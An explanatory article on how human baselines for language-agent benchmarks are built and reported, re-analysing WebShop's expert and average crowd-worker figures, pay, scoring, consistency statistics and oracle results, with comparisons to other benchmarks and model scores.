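# Human baselines for language-agent benchmarks: experts, average workers, variance and typical failures

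## What a human baseline on an agent task measures

A language agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions in an environment (a website, a desktop, a code repository, a game) to carry out an instruction. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how such systems fail, describes the usual process. The agent receives a task, and at each step it may reason and call a tool, and the environment returns a response. This repeats until the agent ends it. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks also report a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The people whose attempts are counted are called baseliners. Headlines that place a model above or below "human level" are usually based on a human baseline.

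*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simple example of an agent task, simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real Amazon products and includes 12,087 instructions written by crowd workers. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The shopper types a query on a search page, and a results page lists ten products at a time, up to fifty in all. Clicking a product opens its page, which has buttons for options such as color and size and links to a fuller description. The shopper can go back, compare products and search again. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final action, and in *WebShop* it ends when the shopper clicks "Buy". The recorded sequence of actions is the episode's trajectory.

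No person judges the purchase. A program compares it with hidden labels and computes a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = k \cdot \frac{a + o + c}{A + O + 1}$$

Here $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of attributes and options that the instruction asks for, and $a$ and $o$ are how many of them the chosen product has. The term $c$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is not, so the fraction is the share of requirements met. The factor $k$ cuts the reward when the product is the wrong type, such as a plant-based meat that has the right dietary labels when the instruction asks for butter. The sneakers have four requirements, since they must be waterproof, soft-soled, black and blue, and under 90 dollars. Someone who buys waterproof, soft-soled sneakers within the price limit but forgets to pick the color meets three of the four and earns 3/4.

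That purchase counts differently in the two usual summaries. The task score is the average reward times 100, so the shoes episode counts as 75 points in that average. The success rate is the share of episodes that meet every requirement, so the same episode counts as a failure. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, lists success rate as a common measure of task completion and includes pass rate among the related terms.

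An exam question usually requires one answer, which someone who knows it can write down in seconds, whereas buying the right sneakers takes perhaps ten actions, any of which can go wrong. In the simplest model, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) sets out for language models, each step succeeds with the same probability $p$ regardless of earlier steps, so all $t$ steps succeed with probability $p^t$. At 95% per step, the chance of completing ten steps without error is only 60%. At 99% per step, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates.

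Real runs can succeed more often than independent steps would, because a performer can notice a mistake and undo it. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of dependent software calls, GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the segments individually. If the segments were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of twenty, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which skips some intermediate checks. Still, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, seems right to call independent compounding a useful null model and not a confirmed law. People recover too. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) planted obstacles in websites, such as a "Saved" message when nothing had been saved. When people repeated a task on these altered sites, their failed attempts had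 about 25 more browser events than their successful ones, which suggests that they kept trying to get around the problem.

The score therefore partly measures effort. Yao and colleagues note that their shopping task needs patience and consistency, which some crowd workers lacked. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 517 people explore small, unfamiliar grid worlds, and they also attribute much of the spread in the results to effort rather than ability.

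The person or agent doing the task also decides when to stop. A shopper who has looked at one product can look at twenty more, or click "Buy". Early commitment means settling on one of the first options found without checking it against the instruction or looking further. An exam question with one short answer leaves little room for this. Agents have a related problem. In 75% of the failures of the six main browser agents that Yin and colleagues tested, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. People may score low because they could not do the task or because they could but stopped too soon, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

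### The choices behind a human score

Several design choices can change the result of a human baseline, most obviously the choice of whom to test. Yao's team hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and Warrier's team used Prolific, a similar service. The eight people in Yin's study were research collaborators. For ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games without instructions, members of the general public came to a testing center. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) draws on professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Students are also commonly tested. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a mathematics contest at MIT that mixed strong undergraduates with subject experts. The contest was not an agent task, but its organizers documented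 their choices unusually well. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language benchmarks, reports that an "expert" ceiling typically came from researchers who had helped create the dataset. Such people know things about the scoring that a stranger does not.

Benchmarks also differ in how they screen and train participants. WebShop gave each candidate five trial tasks and kept the thirteen whose average reward was above 0.75. The best seven of these are the benchmark's "experts", a label based on their results at this task rather than their profession. Warrier's team excluded color-blind people and anyone who failed attention and comprehension checks, and gave the rest a tutorial. The puzzle games came with no task-specific instructions because working out the rules is part of the task.

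Pay varies just as much. WebShop workers earned 0.70 dollars for each completed episode, so a quick purchase earned as much as a careful one. ARC Prize Foundation paid 115 to 140 dollars a session plus 5 dollars for every game solved. The software professionals could earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. The protocol in *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social games, calls for 50 crowd workers to work ten to twelve hours each at an hourly rate, and the paper lists the lack of a performance bonus as a limitation.

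The fairness of a comparison with agents depends on time limits and interfaces. The MIT teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, and Epoch AI thinks more time might have raised their scores substantially. A model's limit is more often a budget of tokens, the units of text it processes, and *Soohak* (2026), another mathematics benchmark, warns that clock time and token budgets are not directly comparable. In WebShop, people used ordinary web pages, while the models worked from a simplified version. In the grid worlds, the display ran at three to eight frames a second for people, while the models had no time limit on each step. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same instructions, response format and tools for both sides. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of computer use across several platforms, adds the same starting state and the same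 final check.

A human baseline also depends on whether people have done the task before. In Yin's study, each person did a task once and then immediately again after a reset. On unmodified websites, the success rate rose from 76.4% on the first attempt to 80.7% on the second, and the median time fell from 75.7 to 32.3 seconds.

Last, few teams can have people attempt every task, so most choose a sample. Yin and colleagues recorded 140 of their 519 tasks, four for each combination of website and difficulty level. Because this sample counts each combination equally, its average has to be reweighted to describe the full benchmark. In the MIT contest, the average team solved 19% of the problems, but 70% of those problems came from the hardest tier, compared with 40% in the full benchmark. Reweighting by tier raises the teams' score to about 30%. Epoch's own writer doubts this adjustment, because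 the same calculation would give the model o4-mini-medium about 37% on the full benchmark, where it had scored 19%.

### One set of results, several human levels

Even after all these choices, the results do not determine a single human level. Suppose three people each try the same four tasks once. Each table cell shows the task score, where 100 is a success, and the minutes spent.

| Invented data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Success rate | Task score |
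|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 (6 min) | 100 (10 min) | 100 (12 min) | 60 (12 min) | 75% | 90 |
| Ben | 100 (4 min) | 50 (4 min) | 50 (5 min) | 100 (14 min) | 50% | 75 |
| Cleo | 100 (2 min) | 40 (1 min) | 40 (1 min) | 0 (1 min) | 25% | 45 |

All of the following are in use as "human performance":

- The mean person has a success rate of 50%, or a task score of 70.
- Selected experts, here the best two of the three, reach 62.5%.
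- The best person, Ana, reaches 75%.
- The composite best takes the best result on each task from whoever achieved it. It is 100%, although nobody solved all four tasks. With pass-or-fail scoring this is the same as the share of tasks that at least one person solved.
- The share of tasks that at least two people solved is 25%.
- The average completion time is 8 minutes over successful attempts and 6 minutes over all attempts.

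An agent that averaged 70% over repeated runs would score higher than the mean person and the selected experts but lower than Ana. Cleo spent a minute or two on each task. If the experimenters exclude Cleo for low effort, the mean person's score becomes 62.5%, the same as the selected experts' score. If they choose the experts based on the same episodes they then report, the experts' reported score partly reflects luck.

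In the MIT contest, whether o4-mini-medium beat the human baseline depends on how the teams' results are summarized. The model solved 22% of the problems, the average team solved 19%, and 35% were solved by at least one of the eight teams. Epoch AI regards the 35% as too generous to people, because eight teams amount to several attempts at each problem while the model had one. Other summaries fall between these two. For their grid worlds, Warrier and colleagues define "human" as the 80th-percentile score on each problem over twenty attempts, and describe this as the average engaged person. On a problem with only right and wrong outcomes, success in about a quarter of the attempts is then enough for full marks, even though the average score would be only about 25%. Completion times can also be selective. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* computes task durations from 286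 of roughly 460 attempts, after removing failures, attempts with irregularities and attempts on tasks outside its selection, so the durations reflect only people who completed the task.

*BetterBench* (2024), a set of quality criteria for benchmarks, includes the criterion that a benchmark state whether its human score comes from an average or an expert group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for a justification when human scores are summarized by neither the mean nor the measure used for the model.

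A single figure also leaves out the spread in performance. Between-person variance, which is how much average performance differs from one person to another, is large in the table. Within-person consistency is how little one person's results vary across comparable attempts. The table can't show it because each person tried each task only once, and Ana might well pass task 4 on another attempt. The spread between people depends a good deal on the tasks. The four main participants in Yin's study ranged from 60% to 89% on their first attempts at unmodified websites, though they did not all do the same tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests single interface components, three people all completed 278 short tasks with action counts that typically differed by about 5%, so it hardly matters who is tested on tasks like those.

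### Three uses of a human score

A human score can show that a benchmark's tasks are possible. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long and repetitive desktop jobs, reports that people completed 82.62% of its tasks and the best agent in its comparison 11.53%, and concludes that the gap is due to the agents' limitations and not to impossible tasks. It matters little who the people were, because one genuine success by anyone proves that a task can be done. The most suitable measure is therefore the share of tasks that at least one person solved, or at least two to guard against flukes. ARC Prize Foundation, for example, considered a game for inclusion only if two or more of ten people had finished it. An average such as 82.62% is less suitable because the remaining 17% could be slips scattered across all the tasks or a group of tasks that nobody can finish.

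A human score can also represent a typical worker's performance, which helps in judging whether an agent would do a job as well as the person now doing it. For this purpose, the sample has to resemble the relevant population, the pay and time have to be realistic, and the score should be the mean or median. The composite best is unsuitable because it doesn't describe any actual worker. Burnell and colleagues, who are interested in people generally rather than one occupation, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of that sample that a system outperforms, so that the result reflects the variation between people.

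The most demanding use of a human baseline is as an upper reference, which readers treat as the best score an agent can be expected to reach. This use requires some reason to think that more people, more time or stronger incentives would not have raised the score much, and small samples rarely provide one. The best of thirteen people will tend to score higher than the best of three, and a composite best cannot fall as more people take part. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the highest score in the human sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. If the baseliners were also tired, hurried or paid a flat rate per episode, even a well-measured maximum may be below what a careful person could achieve, and an agent may exceed it only through greater persistence.

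## Expert and average workers in WebShop

In the abstract of the WebShop paper, Yao and colleagues report that the best model succeeded in 29% of episodes and human experts in 59%. In the body, they add a 50% success rate for "the average human". Both human figures come from the same small pool of crowd workers, and most of the workers included in the average were also experts.

### The task and its partial credit

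For each WebShop instruction, a crowd worker was paid $0.15 to write a request for a real product after seeing its title, category, attributes and buying options. The attributes are short phrases, such as "waterproof", that Yao and colleagues extracted from the product texts. They removed unusable phrases by hand and kept 670, and each product has about three on average. The shopper never sees the list of attributes and has to judge from the title and description. The price limit is always above the product's actual price, so every instruction has at least one correct purchase. Any other product that meets all the requirements also earns full marks.

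Pasting the instruction into the search box is often not enough to find the product. When the team tried this, the intended product was among the first ten results nearly a third of the time, but it was missing from all fifty results more than half of the time. The shop has 1.18 million products, so the wording of the query matters a lot. The team kept 500 of the 12,087 instructions for testing, and the main human and model scores are based on those 500.

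A shopper who forgets to pick the sneakers' color still earns 0.75, although the episode counts as a failure. Buying the wrong type of product can cost much more, because the factor $k$ in the reward formula can be 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. It depends on how well the nouns in the product's title match those in the intended product's title, and on whether the two share a category. A product with a factor of 0.1 is worth at most 10 points out of 100, even if it has every attribute. (As printed, the formula gives 0.5 to products that match well in both title and category, and 1 to some that match less well. That condition is probably the wrong way round.)

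The eight workers in the human evaluation had a success rate of only 50.0% but a task score of 75.5, because failed purchases can earn partial credit. Successful purchases contributed 50 points to the task score and failed ones contributed the other 25.5, so a failed purchase scored 51 on average. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other results.

| | Task score | Success rate | Average score of failed episodes (calculated) |
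|---|---|---|---|
| Best worker | 87.4 | 69.5% | 59 |
| Experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 56 |
| All eight workers in the evaluation | 75.5 | 50.0% | 51 |
| Lowest-scoring worker | 45.8 | 10% | 40 |
| Rule baseline | 45.6 | 9.6% | 40 |

The rule baseline is a script that searches for the exact text of the instruction and buys the first result without choosing any options. It earns no credit for options, but it finds about two thirds of the attributes and usually stays within the price limit, which is enough for 45.6 points. The lowest-scoring worker did no better. The task score therefore has a practical floor of about 45, which makes 75.5 less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 100.

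Task score and success rate can rank results in opposite orders. The team also had crowd workers carry out 100 of the test instructions on the real Amazon and eBay sites, and scored the purchases by hand. On Amazon, the crowd workers had a task score of about 88 and a success rate of 65%. On eBay, their task score of 79.7 was higher than that of the eight workers in WebShop, but their success rate was lower, at 40%. eBay doesn't allow some of the product categories, such as food, so for some instructions the best purchase available may have met only part of the request.

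### Recruitment, coaching and pay

The thirteen workers who passed the trial tasks also received a good deal of coaching. In a written guide, Yao and colleagues asked them to score as high as they could and explained that only the text of the product page, not the pictures, counts toward a match. The guide advised workers to refine their searches and look at several products. It also warned that pasting the whole instruction into the search box and always clicking the first item, which together are the rule baseline's entire strategy, were among the habits that lead to low scores.

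Their pay gave them little reason to follow the advice. They earned 0.70 dollars per completed episode, and the guide told them that the score they saw at the end "won't be used to decide the pay", so only speed affected their hourly income. On the real Amazon site, people took 815 seconds per episode on average. A worker who took that long in WebShop would earn about 3.10 dollars an hour, while one who bought something after two minutes would earn 21 dollars an hour.

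WebShop's workers were told that sloppy work could not reduce their pay, but other research suggests that such incentives matter. *Enhancing Big Data in the Social Sciences with Crowdsourcing* (2016) compared Mechanical Turk workers with trained coders on questions about mental health websites. In one version of the task, the crowd workers answered only 63% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Accuracy improved when workers learned that they could lose pay for sloppy work.

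Passing the trial tasks did not guarantee later effort. The lowest-scoring worker must have averaged more than 75 points on the five trial tasks, but averaged 45.8 in the evaluation. If this worker's rewards had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average of five tasks would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, and someone whose true average was 45.8 would pass by luck less than 2% of the time. The trial tasks may have been easier, or the team may have tested so many candidates that one got lucky. Given how the pay worked, it seems more likely that the worker tried less hard once the paid work began.

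### Who counted as average

Eight of the thirteen qualified workers took part in the evaluation, and five of those eight belonged to the expert pool. The paper's "average human" is the whole group of eight, so the 50.0% is to a large extent the experts' own result. Yao and colleagues don't report the other three workers separately, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that all eight did the same number of episodes, and that the expert figures describe the five experts who took part. The success rate $x$ of the other three then follows from

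$$\frac{5 \cdot 59.6 + 3x}{8} = 50.0$$

which gives $x = 34\%$. The same calculation for the task score gives 64.5.

Either assumption could be wrong. If the experts did half the episodes, the other workers' success rate would be about 40%, and if the experts did 70%, it would be about 28%. The second assumption has some indirect support, because the paper mentions "over 1,600" human demonstrations, and 1,066 of these are for training and development instructions. Unless the total is well over 1,600, the rest amount to little more than one attempt at each of the 500 test instructions. The experts' 59.6% would then be their success rate on only the part of the test set they attempted.

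The best model in the paper had a success rate of 29.1%, which the paper describes as less than half of the experts' rate and only 60% of the average human's. But the model was only about five points behind the estimated 34% for the three workers who were not experts. The 50% average is a misleading guide to how an unselected crowd worker would do at this task, and even the 34% comes from people who had passed a qualification test.

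The wording also leaves it unclear whether the lowest-scoring worker was an expert. Yao and colleagues note "non-negligible variance even within the experts" and, in the same sentence, give figures for the best performer and the "lowest performing worker", which suggests that both were experts. This reading conflicts with the other numbers. If one of five experts succeeded 10% of the time and the five averaged 59.6%, the other four must have averaged 72%, but the best worker managed only 69.5%. The task scores lead to the same contradiction, since the four would need an average of 91.2 and the best worker had 87.4.

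The natural reading could still hold if the experts completed unequal numbers of episodes, but the lowest-scoring worker would have to account for no more than about 13% of the experts' episodes. At that limit, every other expert would have to tie with the best one. A simpler explanation is that the lowest scorer was one of the three non-experts. If all workers completed the same number of episodes, the other two non-experts would then average a success rate of 46% and a task score of about 74, which is plausible. If the lowest scorer was a non-expert, the experts differed from one another much less than the sentence suggests, and the range from 10% to 69.5% describes the whole group of eight.

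### Choosing experts by their results

WebShop counts the top seven of its thirteen workers (half, rounded up) as experts. This cutoff is arbitrary, and a stricter one would probably have raised the expert figure, up to 69.5%, the best worker's result.

Selecting people in this way still makes sense, because someone who clicks "Buy" after a single search shows very little about what a person can do in the shop. Leaving such workers out brings the figure closer to what people achieve when they try, although it then no longer describes crowd workers in general. This seems reasonable for judging whether the tasks leave room for improvement over a weak model, as the original paper did.

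The paper doesn't specify which episodes the team used to rank the workers. If the team used the test episodes, the experts' score includes some good luck. But five of the thirteen workers, two of them experts, took no part in the evaluation, so the team must have ranked at least those five on something else. It could have used the trial tasks or the training demonstrations. If it ranked everyone that way, the experts' test score is free of this bias, but some workers may be in the wrong group. Five trial tasks are too few to rank people reliably. The training and development demonstrations would be a much better basis, with about 80 per worker if all thirteen did equal numbers.

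*StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run an online store, has a more serious selection problem than WebShop. People had a mean score of 0.708, and the best model, DeepSeek, had 0.700. As the paper acknowledges, the human figure for each test condition is one selected outcome, with a retry allowed, while the models' figures average three unselected attempts. The lead of 0.008 could easily disappear without this selection. People also cleared the benchmark's threshold in fewer conditions than DeepSeek did, 39% against 49%. WebShop selected people rather than outcomes, so its experts' bad episodes still count.

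The automatic reward in WebShop also hides part of the difference between experts and other workers. It requires exact wording, so a product described as "easy carry" gets no credit when the instruction calls for "lightweight". Yao and colleagues rescored by hand 100 episodes from "average" workers and 100 from experts. They accepted synonyms unless the product's page also offered the exact wording. For example, choosing blue still earned no credit if the instruction asked for cyan and the page offered it.

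The average workers' score rose from 74.9 to 76.3, while the experts' rose from 81.5 to 89.9, so the gap roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.6 points. Since the new rules could only add points, some increase was inevitable, but it did not have to favor the experts. A likely explanation is that many of the experts' apparent errors were products that met the request but were described in different words, whereas the average workers had more often bought the wrong product.

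*Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (Yang, 2023), a thesis by a WebShop co-author, describes a revised scoring program that recognizes synonyms and searches more of the product page. It gives the experts' episodes 87.7 points, closing most of the gap between their original score and the hand-scored 89.9. It gives the average workers' episodes 74.9. The thesis reports their original score as 72.4 in one place and 74.9 in another, so they gained at most 2.5 points.

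The "average" group in this check probably also mixed experts with non-experts. Its automatic score of 74.9 is close to the 75.5 of all eight workers and well above the 64.5 estimated for the three non-experts. If experts' episodes made up much of the "average" sample, the gap between experts and non-experts is larger than 13.6 points. The experts' success rate of 59.6% is probably also too low, because a single unrecognized synonym can turn a success into a failure. The re-scoring results are averages of partial credit, so they don't show by how much.

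### The consistency figures

Yao and colleagues write that the best worker was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 in score compared with 3.1 for the lowest-scoring worker. A standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. The 2.3 cannot describe single episodes, because most of the best worker's purchases would then have earned between 85 and 90 points, close to the average of 87.4, whereas 69.5% of them earned exactly 100.

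The published figures are enough to work out the smallest spread that is possible. For a worker with task score $\mu$ and a share $p$ of successful episodes, the standard deviation is smallest if all the failed episodes earned the same reward. It is then

$$\sigma_{\min} = (100 - \mu)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For the best worker this is $12.6 \times 1.51$, or about 19 points, and for the lowest-scoring worker it is $54.2 \times 0.33$, or about 18 points. Failed purchases differ in how many requirements they meet, so the actual spreads must have been larger. Neither 2.3 nor 3.1 can therefore be a standard deviation of single episodes on the 100-point scale.

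They could be standard errors, although the paper does not describe them that way. The standard error measures how precisely a worker's mean is known, and equals the standard deviation of single episodes divided by the square root of the number of episodes. With a spread of at least 19 points, a standard error of 2.3 requires at least 68 episodes. For the lowest-scoring worker, a standard error of 3.1 requires at least 34. Dividing 500 test episodes among eight workers gives about 62 each, so these episode counts are plausible.

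The figures seem more likely to be standard errors than spreads for single episodes. If someone had recorded the rewards on a scale from 0 to 10, the figures would correspond to believable spreads of 23 and 31 points, but the paper uses no such scale anywhere else.

If the figures are spreads on a ten-point scale, the best worker was more consistent. If they are standard errors, they also depend on how many episodes each person did, and the best worker's figure might be lower only because that worker did more. For example, two workers whose rewards both have a standard deviation of 24 points per episode would have standard errors of 2.3 after 109 episodes and 3.1 after 60.

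The two workers' task scores are 41.6 points apart. With standard errors of this size, the standard error of that difference would be only about 4 points, which would rule out luck as the main reason for it. These standard errors don't account for the separate uncertainty about how well eight people represent a wider population.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for reports of human baselines to include the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. The WebShop paper, which is three years older, reports all three, as well as the workers' pay and the full text of their guide. It doesn't give each worker's number of episodes and successes, so readers can't check the estimate for the three non-experts, the status of the lowest-scoring worker or the meaning of the 2.3.

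### Comparing models with these workers

A model's score is comparable with these human scores only if the model was tested on the same catalogue, and often it was not. The software that Yao and colleagues released loads just 1,000 products by default, as a quick preview, so a single search can return a twentieth of the catalogue. In *TSBPO*, Yu, Mu and Zhang (2026) trained a small model that succeeded in 81.07% of episodes with this catalogue. That is well above the best worker's 69.5%, but the workers had to search through more than a thousand times as many products, so the result does not show that the model would outperform them on the full catalogue.

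Some versions of the benchmark also differ in their goals and step limits. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses 1,000 products, with program-generated goals instead of human-written instructions, and allows at most 15 actions per episode. WebShop's experts visited about 11 pages per episode on average, but 114 in one case. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) uses 100,000 products and a limit of 25 steps, chosen after a short trial in which a Llama model with a 15-step limit ran out of steps in 80% of episodes.

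Even the price limits can vary. The original code draws them at random each time it starts, unless researchers fix the random seed, as *Repairs for Whom?* did. A model may therefore have a different price limit from the worker who attempted the same instruction. This probably has little effect on the comparison, since the experts' average price score was 97.7 out of 100 in Yang's breakdown.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several large general-purpose models on WebShop in *When Should Agents Think?*. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 53.4% of episodes and GPT-5.5 in 40.2%, though neither is its maker's latest model. A model with 9 billion parameters improved from 15.6% to 53.4% after they trained it on such tasks. If these models searched the full catalogue and followed the same test instructions as the workers, Claude Opus 4.6 falls between the experts (59.6%) and the "average human"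 (50.0%), while GPT-5.5 falls between the "average human" and the three non-expert workers, whose success rate is estimated at 34%.

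## Why WebShop's workers failed and how much better was possible

Yao and colleagues call impatience a common pattern among the weaker workers and print two complete failed episodes as examples. In both, the worker searched once, opened one product, clicked one option and bought the product.

One instruction was to buy a stained glass wall lamp with a bronze finish for less than 190 dollars. The worker searched for "stained glass wall lamp" without mentioning the finish, opened a Tiffany-style lamp with a sunflower design, and bought the 12-inch version, earning a reward of 0.33. The other instruction was to buy a lead-free "bracelet birthday cake jar candle" for less than 50 dollars. That worker searched for the full description, opened a birthday candle, and chose an eight-ounce tin although the instruction was for a jar, earning 0.03.

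Most of the tenfold gap between the candle's reward and the lamp's comes from the factor $k$, the penalty for buying the wrong type of product. Although the worker did buy a candle, the reward of 0.03 almost certainly means that $k$ was 0.1, since otherwise the instruction would need at least fifteen requirements. Without that penalty, the candle would have earned about 0.3, much like the lamp.

Both workers bought the first product they opened, a clear case of early commitment. The printed actions don't show whether it was also the first product listed. The workers' guide had warned against this and included an example in which a shopper tries three queries for one hiking shoe.

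The two successful human episodes in the paper took 8 and 17 actions. One worker needed white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. A query that spelled out "inches in width" led to an unsuitable product, so the worker searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", which is closer to how sellers write sizes. The worker then opened a different product, chose the size and color, and bought it. Another worker wanted a hand-painted pillow cover in a pattern called "gingko light" and opened several products and read their descriptions before returning to the first one and buying it in the right size and pattern.

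The first product opened can therefore be the right one. Someone who had bought the pillow cover immediately, with the same options, would also have earned full marks, in about five actions. Committing early lowers the success rate only when the choice is wrong, so it may be more common than the failures suggest.

A single search doesn't indicate carelessness either, since about three quarters of the experts' test episodes contained only one query. Their shortest episode covered four pages. The experts stood out mostly for what they did after searching, visiting 11 pages on average. Yao and colleagues don't count how many failures fit the impatient pattern, so its share is unknown.

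### Why people stop early

Herbert Simon, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), used the word "satisficing" for setting a standard, looking at options one at a time and taking the first that meets it, when examining every option would take too much effort. This is the only practical approach in a shop with 1.18 million products, and even a careful expert satisfices by stopping at the first product that meets every requirement. In the failed episodes, the shopper set too low a standard, for example "a stained glass lamp", or didn't check whether the product met it.

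People also tend to trust the order of search results. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements as they used Google. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the top one far more. When the researchers secretly swapped the two, students still clicked whichever was on top more often. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google We Trust*, found that students favored results in high positions even when their summaries were less relevant to the task.

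This habit is riskier in WebShop, whose search engine mainly matches words. That is one reason the rule baseline, which always buys the top result, does so badly.

WebShop paid workers a flat amount per episode, with no bonus for a higher reward, which gave them another reason to stop looking. Suppose a worker could earn 10 dollars an hour elsewhere, so that two more minutes of looking cost about 33 cents in lost earnings. If those two minutes raised the expected reward by 0.2, the bonus for a full reward would have to be at least 1.67 dollars to cover the loss, more than twice the flat payment.

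Workers are unlikely to have failed repeatedly because they didn't know the rules, since they had the guide and saw their score after every purchase. They probably didn't lack the ability either, since everyone had passed the trial tasks. Pay was the same for all of them, so it can't by itself explain why one worker scored 87.4 and another 45.8, but it may explain why the weaker worker had no reason to improve.

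Other causes produce identical click records. A worker who thought the lamp was good enough and one who didn't care would both make the same four clicks. The researchers could have separated them by asking, before showing the score, whether the purchase met each requirement. WebShop's search engine always returns the same results for the same query, so anyone with the recorded queries could find out how high each opened product ranked. But people click top results both because they trust the ranking and because the results look relevant, and only an experiment that changes the order, like the one by Joachims and colleagues, can separate the two reasons. Testing for fatigue would require the order and duration of each worker's episodes, which Yao and colleagues don't report.

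### What the search results still offered

To find out whether searching or choosing was harder, Yao and colleagues built an oracle, a test procedure with access to the scoring rule and the hidden labels. It takes one query, tries every combination of options for all fifty results and buys whatever earns the highest reward. The team ran it on all 500 test instructions with queries from four sources.

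| Query given to the oracle | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | 94.9 | 85.4% |
| A query written by a trained language model | 94.5 | 84.2% |
| The expert's first query | 94.5 | 85.6% |
| The expert's last query | 95.5 | 87.8% |

When both use the raw instruction as the search query, the rule baseline succeeds in 9.6% of episodes and the oracle in 85.4%. They get the same search results, so the whole difference comes from how they choose the product and its options.

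The experts failed in 40.4% of their episodes, while the oracle, given the experts' last queries, failed in only 12.2%. A shopper can only buy from the results of the latest search, so the oracle must have succeeded whenever an expert did. If both figures cover the same episodes, a fully correct purchase was available in about 28 of every 40 expert failures, or 70%, so most failures came from mistakes made after the last search.

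The raw instruction, used as a query, does not return the intended product in more than half of the cases, but the oracle still succeeds with it because other products often qualify. For at least 35% of the instructions, the oracle must have found a different product that met every requirement. The wording of the query affects which products appear near the top, so it matters much more to a person who opens only one or two products than to a procedure that tries all fifty.

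Rewriting the query helped the experts a little. The oracle's success rate was 2.2 points higher with their last queries than with their first. Only a quarter of the episodes had more than one query, so the gain within those episodes was about 9 points.

The oracle's score is not fairly comparable with a person's or an agent's, because the oracle needs hundreds or thousands of steps per episode and never has to work out what the instruction means. It shows what is achievable after a single query. Even 87.8% is not a strict ceiling, because every instruction has at least one correct purchase and a shopper can search again. Yao and colleagues note that searching for the exact name of the intended product almost always puts it at the top of the results.

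Some of the experts' apparent loss after the search arose because, unlike the oracle, they couldn't know which wording the scoring program would accept. Hand-scoring with more lenient rules raised their task score from 81.5 to 89.9. The oracle's 95.5 is 14 points above the experts' automatic score. Applying the lenient rules to the oracle too would shrink its lead to between 5.6 points, if its score stayed the same, and 10.1 points, if its score rose to 100.

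In the re-scored episodes, every purchase in the experts' sample was within the price limit and of the right type. In the average workers' sample, 5 of 100 purchases were too expensive, and the type score was 92.9 out of 100. Workers could usually have spotted either mistake by glancing at the product page, so the mistakes are better explained by workers committing to a product early than by a lack of skill.

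The automatic scorer probably understates the gap between the groups, but perhaps by less than the hand-scored totals suggest. Hand scoring raised the average workers' attribute score by 3.6 points and their option score by 6.5. For typical instructions, with two or three requirements besides the price, those gains would add about 3 points to the total, twice the reported increase of 1.4. The hand-scored gap may therefore be about 12 points rather than the reported 13.6.

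### The same instructions on Amazon and eBay

In the trials on real shopping sites, crowd workers had a 65% success rate on Amazon, higher than the experts' 59.6% in WebShop, but the Amazon figure comes from hand-scoring. The hand-scored task scores are similar, at 88.2 on Amazon and 89.9 for the WebShop experts. If the hand-scoring was equally lenient for both, the crowd workers did about as well on Amazon as the experts did in WebShop.

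The workers also lost points in the same places. On Amazon, they stayed within the price limit every time and almost always bought the right type of product, but their option score was only 76.3. On eBay it was 70.1.

The workers averaged nearly 14 minutes per Amazon episode, which doesn't suggest that they were buying the first thing they saw. But they may have spent less time than that shopping, since crowd workers can leave a task open while they do something else. The paper's trained models took less than 8 seconds and succeeded in 25% to 27% of the Amazon episodes.

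The rule baseline's success rate doubled to 19% on Amazon and fell to 7% on eBay. Yao and colleagues attribute the Amazon result to a better search engine. A shopper who chooses a product early depends heavily on good search rankings, so the same carelessness would look more competent on Amazon than in WebShop.

### The expert score as an upper bound

*Fleet of Agents* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) used the human experts' score of 82.1 "as an upper bound for quality". Its method runs several copies of a language model in parallel and regularly moves them to the most promising positions found so far. With GPT-3.5, the method reached a task score of 75.6 on 50 sampled tasks.

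The WebShop paper contains several reasons to doubt that bound. The best worker scored 87.4, the experts scored 89.9 when people graded their purchases, and the oracle scored 95.5. The 82.1 is the average score of a few crowd workers on flat pay, which gives no reason to treat it as a limit. The comparison is also imprecise. If rewards have a standard deviation of about 30 points, an average over 50 tasks is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, more than the 6.5-point gap between the agent and the experts.

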